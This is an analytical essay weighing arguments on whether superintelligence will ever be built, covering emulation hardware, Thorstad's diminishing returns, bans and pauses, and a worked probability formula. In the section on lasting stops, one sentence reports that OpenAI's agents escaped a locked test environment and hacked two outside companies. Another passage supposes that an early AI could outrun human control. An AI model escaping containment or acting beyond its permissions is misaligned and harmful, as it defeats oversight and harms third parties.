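Chalmers divides the last step into two premises. His extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI+ (cleverer than any human), and his amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++ (as far above us as we are above mice).

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Almost every program can be improved, and if a learning procedure produces a human-level system, its developers can refine the procedure or run it for longer. Biological reproduction also produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy only thinks more like the original. He concludes that emulation needs another method to take it past the human level,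 though he expects emulation to help people find one.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough for AI+. A sceptic who denies that software can go even that far has to put its limit almost exactly at the human level. The best argument for such a limit is probably that today's systems learn mainly from human writing, and a perfect imitator of people would be no better than people. But programs that learned chess by playing against themselves soon surpassed every human player, and the proofs of 2026 settled problems that the best mathematicians couldn't. It would also be a strange coincidence if the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, had reached the physical limit of intelligence.

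The amplification premise is harder to defend. If each system can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence will exceed 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

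A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a good test case: a superteacher who is better than every existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. The superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one, presumably because the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. An unedited emulation has the same kind of brain as those pupils.

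Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling depends on how fast they diminish. If the first generation gains 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, so that the nth generation gains 10%/n, there is no ceiling, and intelligence doubles after roughly 620 generations. But growing tenfold takes about six billion generations, so for practical purposes there is still a ceiling.

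### Speed

The simplest way to improve on an emulated person is to run her faster. Whether this could ever produce superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are different, so a system that only gets faster doesn't get more intelligent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimates that someone running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

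The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known reason to doubt that speed alone would make a mind superintelligent. In 1993 he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't. But a sped-up human mind would have an advantage over the dog's, because people can write down their ideas and build on them. People got from Galileo's physics to quantum mechanics in about 300 years without any improvement in their brains.

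In his reply to critics, Chalmers moved some way towards Bostrom. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that such a being, if not as far above us as we are above mice, is at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He was also content to leave it a matter of definition whether faster thinking counts as more intelligence.

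In that example, even with hundreds of copies working together, each would have to run 158 million times as fast as a person, because five years is about 158 million seconds. Detailed brain models typically advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. To run that fast, a model would have to finish each step in less than a trillionth of a second, during which light travels about a fifth of a millimetre. No computer big enough to hold a brain model could pass signals across it in that time.

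More modest speeds look possible in principle. At 1,000 times human speed, light travels 30 metres in each step, which leaves room for a compact machine. An emulation on present chips would run much slower. If engineers spread the more detailed model from the 2025 report over 20,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, each chip would have to do about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations a second to keep up with a living brain. An H100 can do roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second of the kind brain models use. Arithmetic alone would limit the emulation to about eight times human speed, and communication between the chips would slow it further. So a sceptic who counts speed as intelligence can't rely on physics to keep emulations slow, but she can fairly say that a thousandfold speed-up would need very different hardware.

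### How many emulations the world's chips could run

Schons estimates that a human emulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need very roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of these chips.

This range assumes that the program ignores each synapse until a signal reaches it. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so this greatly reduces the arithmetic, and memory becomes the main limit. A program that updated every synapse at every step would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which would take nearly 80,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone. The range is also too low for an emulation that learns, because the computer has to keep track of how each synapse is changing. If that doubled the memory to 6 petabytes, one emulation would need 75,000 H100s. Engineers might save memory by deleting the weakest synapses, but nobody knows how many they could delete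 without damaging the mind.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, there would be about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million running. As a rough check, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the largest sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of about 44 million, although some of those sites were still under construction.

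| Chips per emulation | Emulations on all 40 million chips | Emulations on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 75,000 | About 530 | About 5 |

These figures treat every chip as an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by the number of 8-bit operations they can do and doesn't account for memory, which is what an emulation mostly needs. This makes little difference for at least one important chip, Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100s and has 192 gigabytes of memory, or 83 gigabytes per H100-equivalent.

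If all the AI chips in the world could emulate only a couple of thousand people at about normal speed, emulation would add very little to humanity's brainpower. It would also be very expensive. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, one emulated scientist would cost $40,000 an hour.

But nobody has an emulation to run on today's chips, and even on Schons's optimistic estimate nobody will until the late 2040s. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep rising so fast. But even if the world's stock of computing power only doubled every two years from now on, it would be about 2,000 times as large by 2048 and could run four million emulations at 20,000 chips each. Engineers might also find that they could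 simplify each neuron and synapse until an emulation fitted on 200 chips, in which case even the present stock could run 200,000. That might be impossible without damaging the mind, and we won't know until someone has a working emulation to simplify.

### Copies

Copying minds could expand a workforce faster than hiring people, since training a scientist takes decades but duplicating a trained one might take hours. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson described a possible economy of emulated workers, or "ems". He assumed that people would learn to copy brains long before they understood them, so his ems have recognisably human minds. In his scenario, employers make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and competition between the copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times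 as fast as we do, and the economy doubles every month or so.

The world Hanson describes depends on cheap hardware. Many employers would hire an em at $40 an hour, but none would at $40,000. Even if he is wrong about much of the economics, he could still be right that enough emulated human minds, running fast enough, could transform the world without anyone making them more intelligent.

A thousand copies of one physicist might not amount to a superintelligence, because they would share her blind spots and might all get stuck in the same place. A team made of copies of the best physicist, the best negotiator, the best novelist and so on would do better. Bostrom's objection that nobody can talk to the scientific community in real time wouldn't apply to this team, because at 1,000 times human speed its members could hold a seventeen-minute meeting within a second of being asked a question.

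Someone who accepts speed and collective superintelligence should probably count such a team as a superintelligence. She can then keep k high only if she thinks emulations will always be slow or expensive to run. Someone who shares Chalmers's original definition can keep k high for longer, because people would still have to make the emulations smarter to meet it.

### Editing an emulated mind

With an emulation of a brain, researchers could save a copy, change something, test the result and go back to the saved version if it was worse, which surgeons can't do with a living brain. The changes might include adding neurons to a region that limits working memory or adjusting how quickly synapses change.

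Suppose one change in a thousand makes a mind 1% better at research, and these improvements can be combined. Seventy of them would double its ability, and finding them would take about 70,000 trials. If each trial lasted a month and a thousand emulations ran at once, the work would take about six years. These numbers are invented, and the improvements may not combine. A brain is the product of many compromises, so a change that improves memory might make a person anxious or rigid, and two changes that each help could do harm together. Common drugs already alter people's memory and mood through small changes in brain chemistry. The experiments would also be horrifying if emulations are conscious, since most of the failures would be people with damaged minds.

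Progress could stall at the human level if human brains are at a local maximum, where every small change makes them worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways and every one of them would have to make it worse. He adds that designers can jump to a quite different design that looks promising, which he calls "hill-leaping". This is a reasonable answer for software but a weaker one for emulation, because people who copied a brain without understanding it may not know which other designs are promising.

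Emulated people could also do AI research, which would be another route to Chalmers's extendible method. But k is defined on the assumption that software designed by biological people never suffices. If that is because superintelligent programs are impossible, emulated programmers will fail too, however many there are, but a few million tireless ones might succeed if biological people just never found the right idea. So the sceptic has to return to why software failed before deciding whether emulated researchers lower k.

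### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the most careful cases against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but denies that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Part of his argument is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first and each further one takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. Replacing human researchers with artificial ones doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the difficulty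 lies in the problem.

Bottlenecks slow growth as well. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't change the other tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Improving AI also involves building mines, power stations and chip factories, which takes time. Some circuit parts are already only about ten atoms wide, so they are getting close to physical limits.

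Thorstad adds that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

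This last point depends heavily on how you measure performance. Elo ratings, the usual measure for chess and Go, are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The steady gains were also enough to take chess programs from losing to the world champion to being unbeatable by humans.

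Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who invented the computer, from an average person, who invents nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Chalmers's example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and didn't invent computers.

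If Thorstad is right, we should doubt that AI will go from human-level to godlike in a few months or years. His arguments give much less support to the claim that superintelligence will never arrive. To show how demanding the singularity hypothesis is, he points out that at 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is far too slow for an explosion, but anyone who says "never" has to rule out even growth that slow. Similarly, computer chips improved enormously even though research productivity fell eighteen-fold, because companies kept spending more on research. Thorstad also allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Such research might be enough to reach superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, though hardly as Chalmers does.

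Hanson had made a related point in the symposium on Chalmers's paper. He thought the paper's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that at three IQ points a decade, people would gain only 90 points in 300 years. This is a good reply about the next few centuries, but it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence will never arrive. Someone making that claim can argue instead that such trends stop, and IQ scores have already stopped rising in several rich countries.

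Thorstad's case would support "never" only if returns shrank fast enough to impose a ceiling below superintelligence. Physical limits do guarantee a ceiling somewhere, but neither Thorstad nor anyone else has shown that it is near the human level.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence from 2025 was mixed. In May, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that test well. AlphaEvolve made one important step in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AI had improved the process that produces it, but the small overall gain also illustrates Thorstad's bottlenecks. Two months later, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools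 had made them faster.

Those tools are far out of date. The results from 2026, such as the rapid improvement in choosing experiments in TasteVal and the faster fall in pretraining loss, look much more like acceleration. But they don't separate the effect of AI doing the research from that of people spending more on chips and staff. They also cover a short period, so Thorstad's point about Turing applies here too, that fast growth at one point on a curve doesn't show what the rest of the curve looks like. Still, the view that AI would be no help in improving AI is harder to defend than it was in 2022.

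### Whether intelligence is one scale

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He therefore rejects the idea of a ladder with mice near the bottom and superintelligence at the top. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any of us. He expects people to build many new kinds of mind, each good at different things.

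Kelly seems right that squirrels outdo humans at some tasks, but the usual definition of superintelligence, greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains, doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A system would meet it by being much better than the best humans at physics, negotiation, writing and nearly everything else people care about, even if it were worse than a squirrel at finding nuts.

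The amplification argument relies on amounts of intelligence, but Chalmers offers a version that doesn't. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, since a better programmer can write a program that is a better programmer still. H is anything people care about, such as skill at science. If G keeps growing and large enough increases in G bring increases in H, then H will grow as well. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how closely such abilities are linked, and that the link is more plausible for science than for happiness. But a brilliant programmer who is a poor diplomat could still provide the link if she can write a program that is good at diplomacy.

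Kelly's best reply is that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be excellent at everything. This is plausible for a single mind with fixed resources. But to conclude that superintelligence will never arrive, a sceptic would have to show that the same trade-offs also prevent a large team of specialised programs, each doing a different job, from being excellent at everything.

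## How superintelligence could stay unbuilt though possible

A sceptic could be wrong about what machines can do and still be right that superintelligence will never arrive, because people don't build everything they could. In the formula for "never", d is her credence in a lasting stop.

Chalmers's defeaters include disasters, disinclination (people don't want to build superintelligence) and active prevention (other people don't let them). He defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" would be true almost by definition. The line between lacking the capacity and being kept from using it is sometimes blurry. A shortage of energy to run the machines, for example, could equally well count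 as either.

A sceptic who relies on d is making a claim about what people will do. She can agree with the enthusiasts on every technical question, and she needs evidence about politics and catastrophes more than about computers. This claim is in tension with the rest of her case, because few people would try to ban a machine they think is impossible. Progress that makes her less confident that software will fail may also make her more confident that there will be a ban. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that people might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

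Chalmers considers defeaters the most serious obstacle to superintelligence, and thinks a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent it is more likely than a disaster. But he finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters.

### Extinction and setbacks

Extinction would permanently prevent superintelligence if it came first and nothing else carried on the work. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) collects some estimates. John Leslie put the probability that humanity will die out within five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the 21st century. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster ever occurring below 25%, where an existential disaster means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

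The sceptic can't simply use one of these figures as d. Bostrom points out that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Leslie's estimate rests partly on the Doomsday argument, a relative of Pereira's argument from finding ourselves human. A bigger problem is that some of the danger comes from superintelligence itself. If superintelligent machines killed everyone, superintelligence would have arrived, so "never" would be false. If a third of Leslie's 30% came from that source, only the other 20% would count towards d. A less capable AI that wiped people out is a borderline case, since it might go on to build something smarter.

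A catastrophe with survivors would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Bostrom imagines a pandemic that kills 95% of people or more but spares some groups that quarantined themselves in time. Five per cent of today's population is about 400 million people, roughly twice as many as were alive in the year 1. If their descendants had to start again from farming, they might need another 10,000 years to get back to computers. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never recover from. The most plausible cause may be a shortage of fuel, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. A shortage would probably slow a second industrial revolution, but it's hard to see why it would make one impossible.

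Civilisation could also collapse repeatedly, each time before anyone built superintelligence. For this to go on forever, every civilisation would have to collapse in time, and some people would have to survive each collapse. Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in superintelligence and a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The chance of the pattern lasting 50 cycles is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it is as likely to end in superintelligence as in extinction.

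### Losing interest

People sometimes abandon things they know how to do. After December 1972, nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century, mainly because no government wanted to pay for it. Chalmers thinks most people may likewise turn against creating AI of human-level intelligence or higher as it gets closer.

Most people's lack of interest won't keep superintelligence unbuilt if a small group can build it. Bostrom argues that even a neglected technology tends to get easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Suppose that building superintelligence would cost $10 billion today and that the cost halves every two years. It would cost about $10 million after 20 years and $10,000 after 40. At $10 billion, only the governments and large companies that could afford it would have to stay uninterested, but at $10,000 every hobbyist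 would have to as well.

AI systems might be better than people at staying uninterested in building superintelligence. Chalmers suggests that AI+ systems, which are more intelligent than any human, might decline to create smarter successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that it wasn't in their interests. They might also stop everyone else from building superintelligence. This depends on which systems come first, since an early AI+ that greatly valued creating smarter ones might succeed before anybody could control it. The idea also helps only a sceptic who shares Chalmers's demanding definition of superintelligence, because an AI that could police the whole world might already be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

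### How long a ban would last

If every country banned superintelligence and the ban had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting 100 years and about a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. Each lapse would give builders another chance, though they would still have to build the machine, and governments might restore the ban before they succeeded.

As with the endless failure of software, the ban has a real prospect of lasting forever only if the yearly chance of its ending falls fast. If that yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, the ban has about a 48% chance of lasting forever. To raise that to 95%, the yearly chance would have to halve about every three years.

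Stable enforcement could reduce the chance that a ban on superintelligence lapses. Bostrom notes in his shorter 2009 chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A single world government would have no such competitors, and new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt. If nobody alive had ever trained a large AI model and no copies of the programs survived, even a lapse might do little harm for decades. But papers and programs are very easy to copy, and a ban that left the rest of computer science alone would leave most of the relevant knowledge in use.

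Cheaper computing would make a ban on superintelligence harder to maintain, because more people could break it and inspectors would have more machines to watch. If the yearly chance of the ban failing starts at 1% and doubles every 50 years, the ban has an 11% chance of lasting a century, compared with 37% if the yearly chance stays at 1%. The number of countries matters even more. If ten countries each have an independent 1% chance of abandoning the ban in any year, and the ban ends if any one of them does, its chance of lasting a century is about one in 23,000.

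Countries have an obvious reason not to hold back from building advanced AI. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent human-level AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. AI companies face a similar dilemma. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much the same about slowing down. If they mean it, a worldwide agreement is more achievable than the present race suggests, but it would need to hold for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

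Bostrom adds a less obvious difficulty, which is that the means of enforcing a permanent halt could themselves transform the human condition. For example, a government monitoring every computer on Earth for ten thousand years to prevent superintelligence would find a very capable AI extremely useful.

The ban would also have to cover emulation. The economist Mehmet Ismail, in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), recommends strict regulation of digital brain cloning. He also proves that "superhuman" AI can't exist under certain rules, which let a perfectly rational person read the AI's source code before choosing how to respond. But he counts an AI as superhuman only if that person can't outperform it in any game, so the proof doesn't rule out a machine that is a far better scientist than anyone alive.

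### What people proposed in 2026

Several American proposals from 2026 could pass for a lasting stop in a headline.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | 25 March | Stop the construction of new data centers | Until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | Develop tools for slowing AI down | No stop or delay yet |
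| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | The ban permanently, the pause until a regulator has rules in place |
| Amodei's plan | 30 November | Make developers wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days for each model |

Only the September bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, aims at a permanent stop. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition describes something closer to human-level AI than to what superintelligence usually means, so an effective ban would stop developers well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Offenders could go to prison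 for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, without which developers could work in other countries.

An ordinary law that is called "permanent" has no expiry date, but a later Congress can still repeal it. Even the United States' constitutional ban on alcohol lasted less than 14 years. The Sanders-Casar bill had not become law by early December. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January. That may help the bill, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

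More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter. Its main request is for US support in developing the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the signatories are not asking anyone to use them now.

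In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He instead wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, much shorter than the one he recommends for the industry, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even these modest ideas were received coolly outside the company.

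Such delays give little support to "never". If superintelligence were 20 generations of models away, a 90-day wait at every generation would postpone it by about five years. Because a catastrophe could happen in that time, the delay would raise d slightly, by about half a percentage point if the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. A temporary pause could also become a long one if people kept renewing it. But a five-year pause would need 19 renewals to last a century, and if each has a 95% chance, the probability of getting them all is 0.38. That makes the pause about as durable as the ban with a 1% yearly chance of lapsing.

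### Whether people build whatever they can

Superintelligence could be possible and still never be built, though enthusiasts sometimes assume otherwise. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations change what companies find profitable. One precedent is a spaceship that American physicists began designing in the late 1950s, which would have been propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, the project ended soon afterwards, and nobody has built such a ship since.

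A ban with a 1% chance of lapsing each year would have a 53% chance of lasting 63 years. So a 63-year record can't show whether a ban will last forever or will probably fail within another century or two.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the enthusiasts' assumption. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". He doesn't present it as a certainty, and describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of work to produce. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

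The conjecture is also about capabilities, and Bostrom is clear that having a capability doesn't mean using it. People could learn exactly how to build a superintelligence and choose not to, but they would have to keep making that choice for it to stay unbuilt.

The proviso covers only a lasting halt to science as a whole. If a catastrophe ended scientific research for good, superintelligence would never arrive and the conjecture would still be true. If people banned only superintelligence, the proviso wouldn't apply, and the ban would have to hold while progress in neighbouring fields kept making superintelligence easier to build.

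## A worked estimate and how to check it

Once a sceptic has a credence in a lasting stop, she has all four inputs for the formula

P(never) = d + (1 − d) · s · [e + (1 − e)k].

Here d is her credence that there will be a lasting stop, s that software never suffices, e that emulation fails given that software has failed, and k that a successful emulation never leads to superintelligence. Nobody knows the right values. The three people in the table are invented, and their numbers only illustrate how the formula works.

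| Step | Firm sceptic | Undecided | Confident in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: s, e, k, d | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Emulation route stays closed: e + (1 − e)k | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Software fails too: multiply by s | 0.774 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| No lasting stop: multiply by 1 − d | 0.735 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| Add d | 0.785 | 0.217 | 0.123 |
| P(never) | About 79% | About 22% | About 12% |

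The firm sceptic, for example, gives emulation a 0.8 chance of failing and a 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 chance of succeeding but leading nowhere, for a total of 0.86. Software must also fail, so she multiplies by 0.9 to get 0.774. This figure applies only if there is no lasting stop, so she multiplies it by 0.95 and then adds 0.05 for the chance of a stop.

### Which input matters to whom

The firm sceptic's answer is most sensitive to s. Changing s by 0.1 moves her answer by about 8 percentage points, compared with 6 for e and about 2 for k or d.

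The undecided person's answer is most sensitive to d, changing by nearly 9 points when d changes by 0.1. But she is probably much less sure of s than of d, and raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise her probability of "never" from 22% to 39%. Emulation matters less. Her answer would rise only from 15% to 28% if she went from being certain that emulation will succeed to being certain that it will fail.

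The person who is confident in software gets 10 of her 12 points from the lasting stop. Arguments about brain scanning could hardly change her estimate, but a good argument about treaties or pandemics might change it a lot. Her disagreement with the firm sceptic is almost entirely about software. If the sceptic changed only s, to 0.05, the sceptic's estimate would drop from 79% to 9%.

Suppose someone thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right. She should average their answers, which gives 38%. If she averages their inputs and puts those into the formula, she gets only 32%, because her value for e is too low. The three values of e average 0.57, but e applies only if software has failed, and that failure would be a strong sign that the firm sceptic was right. Taking this into account raises e to 0.73.

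### What 95% would take

At 79%, the firm sceptic thinks superintelligence will probably never arrive, but she still gives it about a one in five chance. Strengthening one technical denial won't get her to 95%. She would reach 87% if she became certain that software will never suffice, and about 90% if she became certain that emulation will fail, because she would still give software a probability of 0.1. Changing a single input could get her to 95% only if that input were d, which would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.78.

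She could just reach 95% by strengthening both denials, raising s to 0.975 and e to 0.96. Software's chance of success would then fall from one in ten to one in forty, and emulation's from one in five to one in twenty-five. She could also reach 95% by finding a new argument that rules out both routes at once, if she was 77% sure it was sound and would keep her present numbers if it wasn't.

### Three people who said "never"

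Looking at how similar claims have turned out is one way to judge whether anyone should be that confident. In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the heavenly bodies but could never, by any means, study their chemical composition. He reasoned that people can't touch a star or bring a piece of it home, so they can learn about it only by looking.

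In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element emits and absorbs its own set of colours. Scientists could therefore identify elements in the Sun's outer layers from the dark lines in sunlight, which Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped two decades before Comte's book. Comte was right that people could only look, but he underestimated how much they could learn by looking.

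The astronomer Simon Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He argued that large flying machines are at a disadvantage because weight grows faster than wing area. Doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. However, lift also rises with the square of speed, so the bigger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed holds an aeroplane up, but he couldn't see how the pilot would slow down and land.

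Newcomb's claim about flight was closer to "not with known materials and sources of power" than to "never". People usually quote him as saying that flight was impossible, which is a little unfair, because he thought the twentieth century might well discover forces that would carry people between continents. His claim was still wrong, since the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine.

Ernest Rutherford was closer to being right. In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atomic nuclei, and he was right that these used far more energy than they produced. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it had carried, but nearly all of them missed. But the physicist Leo Szilard read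 the report and soon thought of a different process, a chain reaction, in which each neutron that a nucleus absorbs releases more neutrons. A reactor based on this idea ran in Chicago in December 1942.

All three men understood the known methods well, but they, or the people who quoted them, mistakenly treated an argument about those methods as an argument about every method.

### Claims of impossibility that held

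In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or methods for trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, and neither decision has turned out to be a mistake.

The proof about angles came in 1837, from Pierre Wantzel. Each step with an unmarked ruler and a compass finds a point where lines or circles cross, which amounts to solving an equation no harder than a quadratic. The lengths that people can construct this way therefore satisfy irreducible equations (ones that don't factor into simpler ones) of degree 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Trisecting an angle of 60° would require constructing x = cos 20°. Since cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, and cos 60° is ½, x has to satisfy

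8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This equation is irreducible and has degree 3, which isn't a power of two, so no sequence of steps can produce x. The proof covers every possible construction, but only with those tools. Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it.

The case against perpetual motion rests on a law of nature. Energy is conserved, so a machine that does work without a supply of energy has to stop, whatever its design.

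Wantzel's theorem and the conservation of energy rule out whole classes of methods, including ones nobody has invented. A sceptic about superintelligence needs an equally general argument. Landgrebe and Smith tried to give one based on complex systems, but several of its premises are doubtful. Most other arguments against superintelligence are more like Newcomb's argument against flying machines, which covered only known methods.

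The Academy's decision is a better precedent for her than the proofs are. In 1775 nobody had proved that trisection was impossible, and physicists didn't state the conservation of energy in its general form until the 1840s. So people can be right to say "never" before they can prove it. But the Academy had seen many attempts, all of which had failed, while attempts to make software do intellectual work have often succeeded. The comparison is therefore less helpful to her than it first seems.

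Natural examples matter as well. Newcomb could see birds fly, and physicists in 1933 knew that radium gives out energy, but nobody has found anything in nature that runs forever without a supply of energy. Human brains show that a physical system can reach human-level intelligence. No natural example shows that anything can greatly exceed it, so the sceptic has a stronger case against superintelligence than against human-level AI.

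Comte, Newcomb and Rutherford are also a very biased sample, because people remember a "never" mainly when it fails. Suppose people make 1,000 such claims and 950 are right. If ten of the 50 failures become famous but only two of the successes do, ten of the twelve famous claims will be wrong. The sceptic therefore can't use this record to estimate how likely she is to be wrong. It is more useful for working out what kind of argument she needs.

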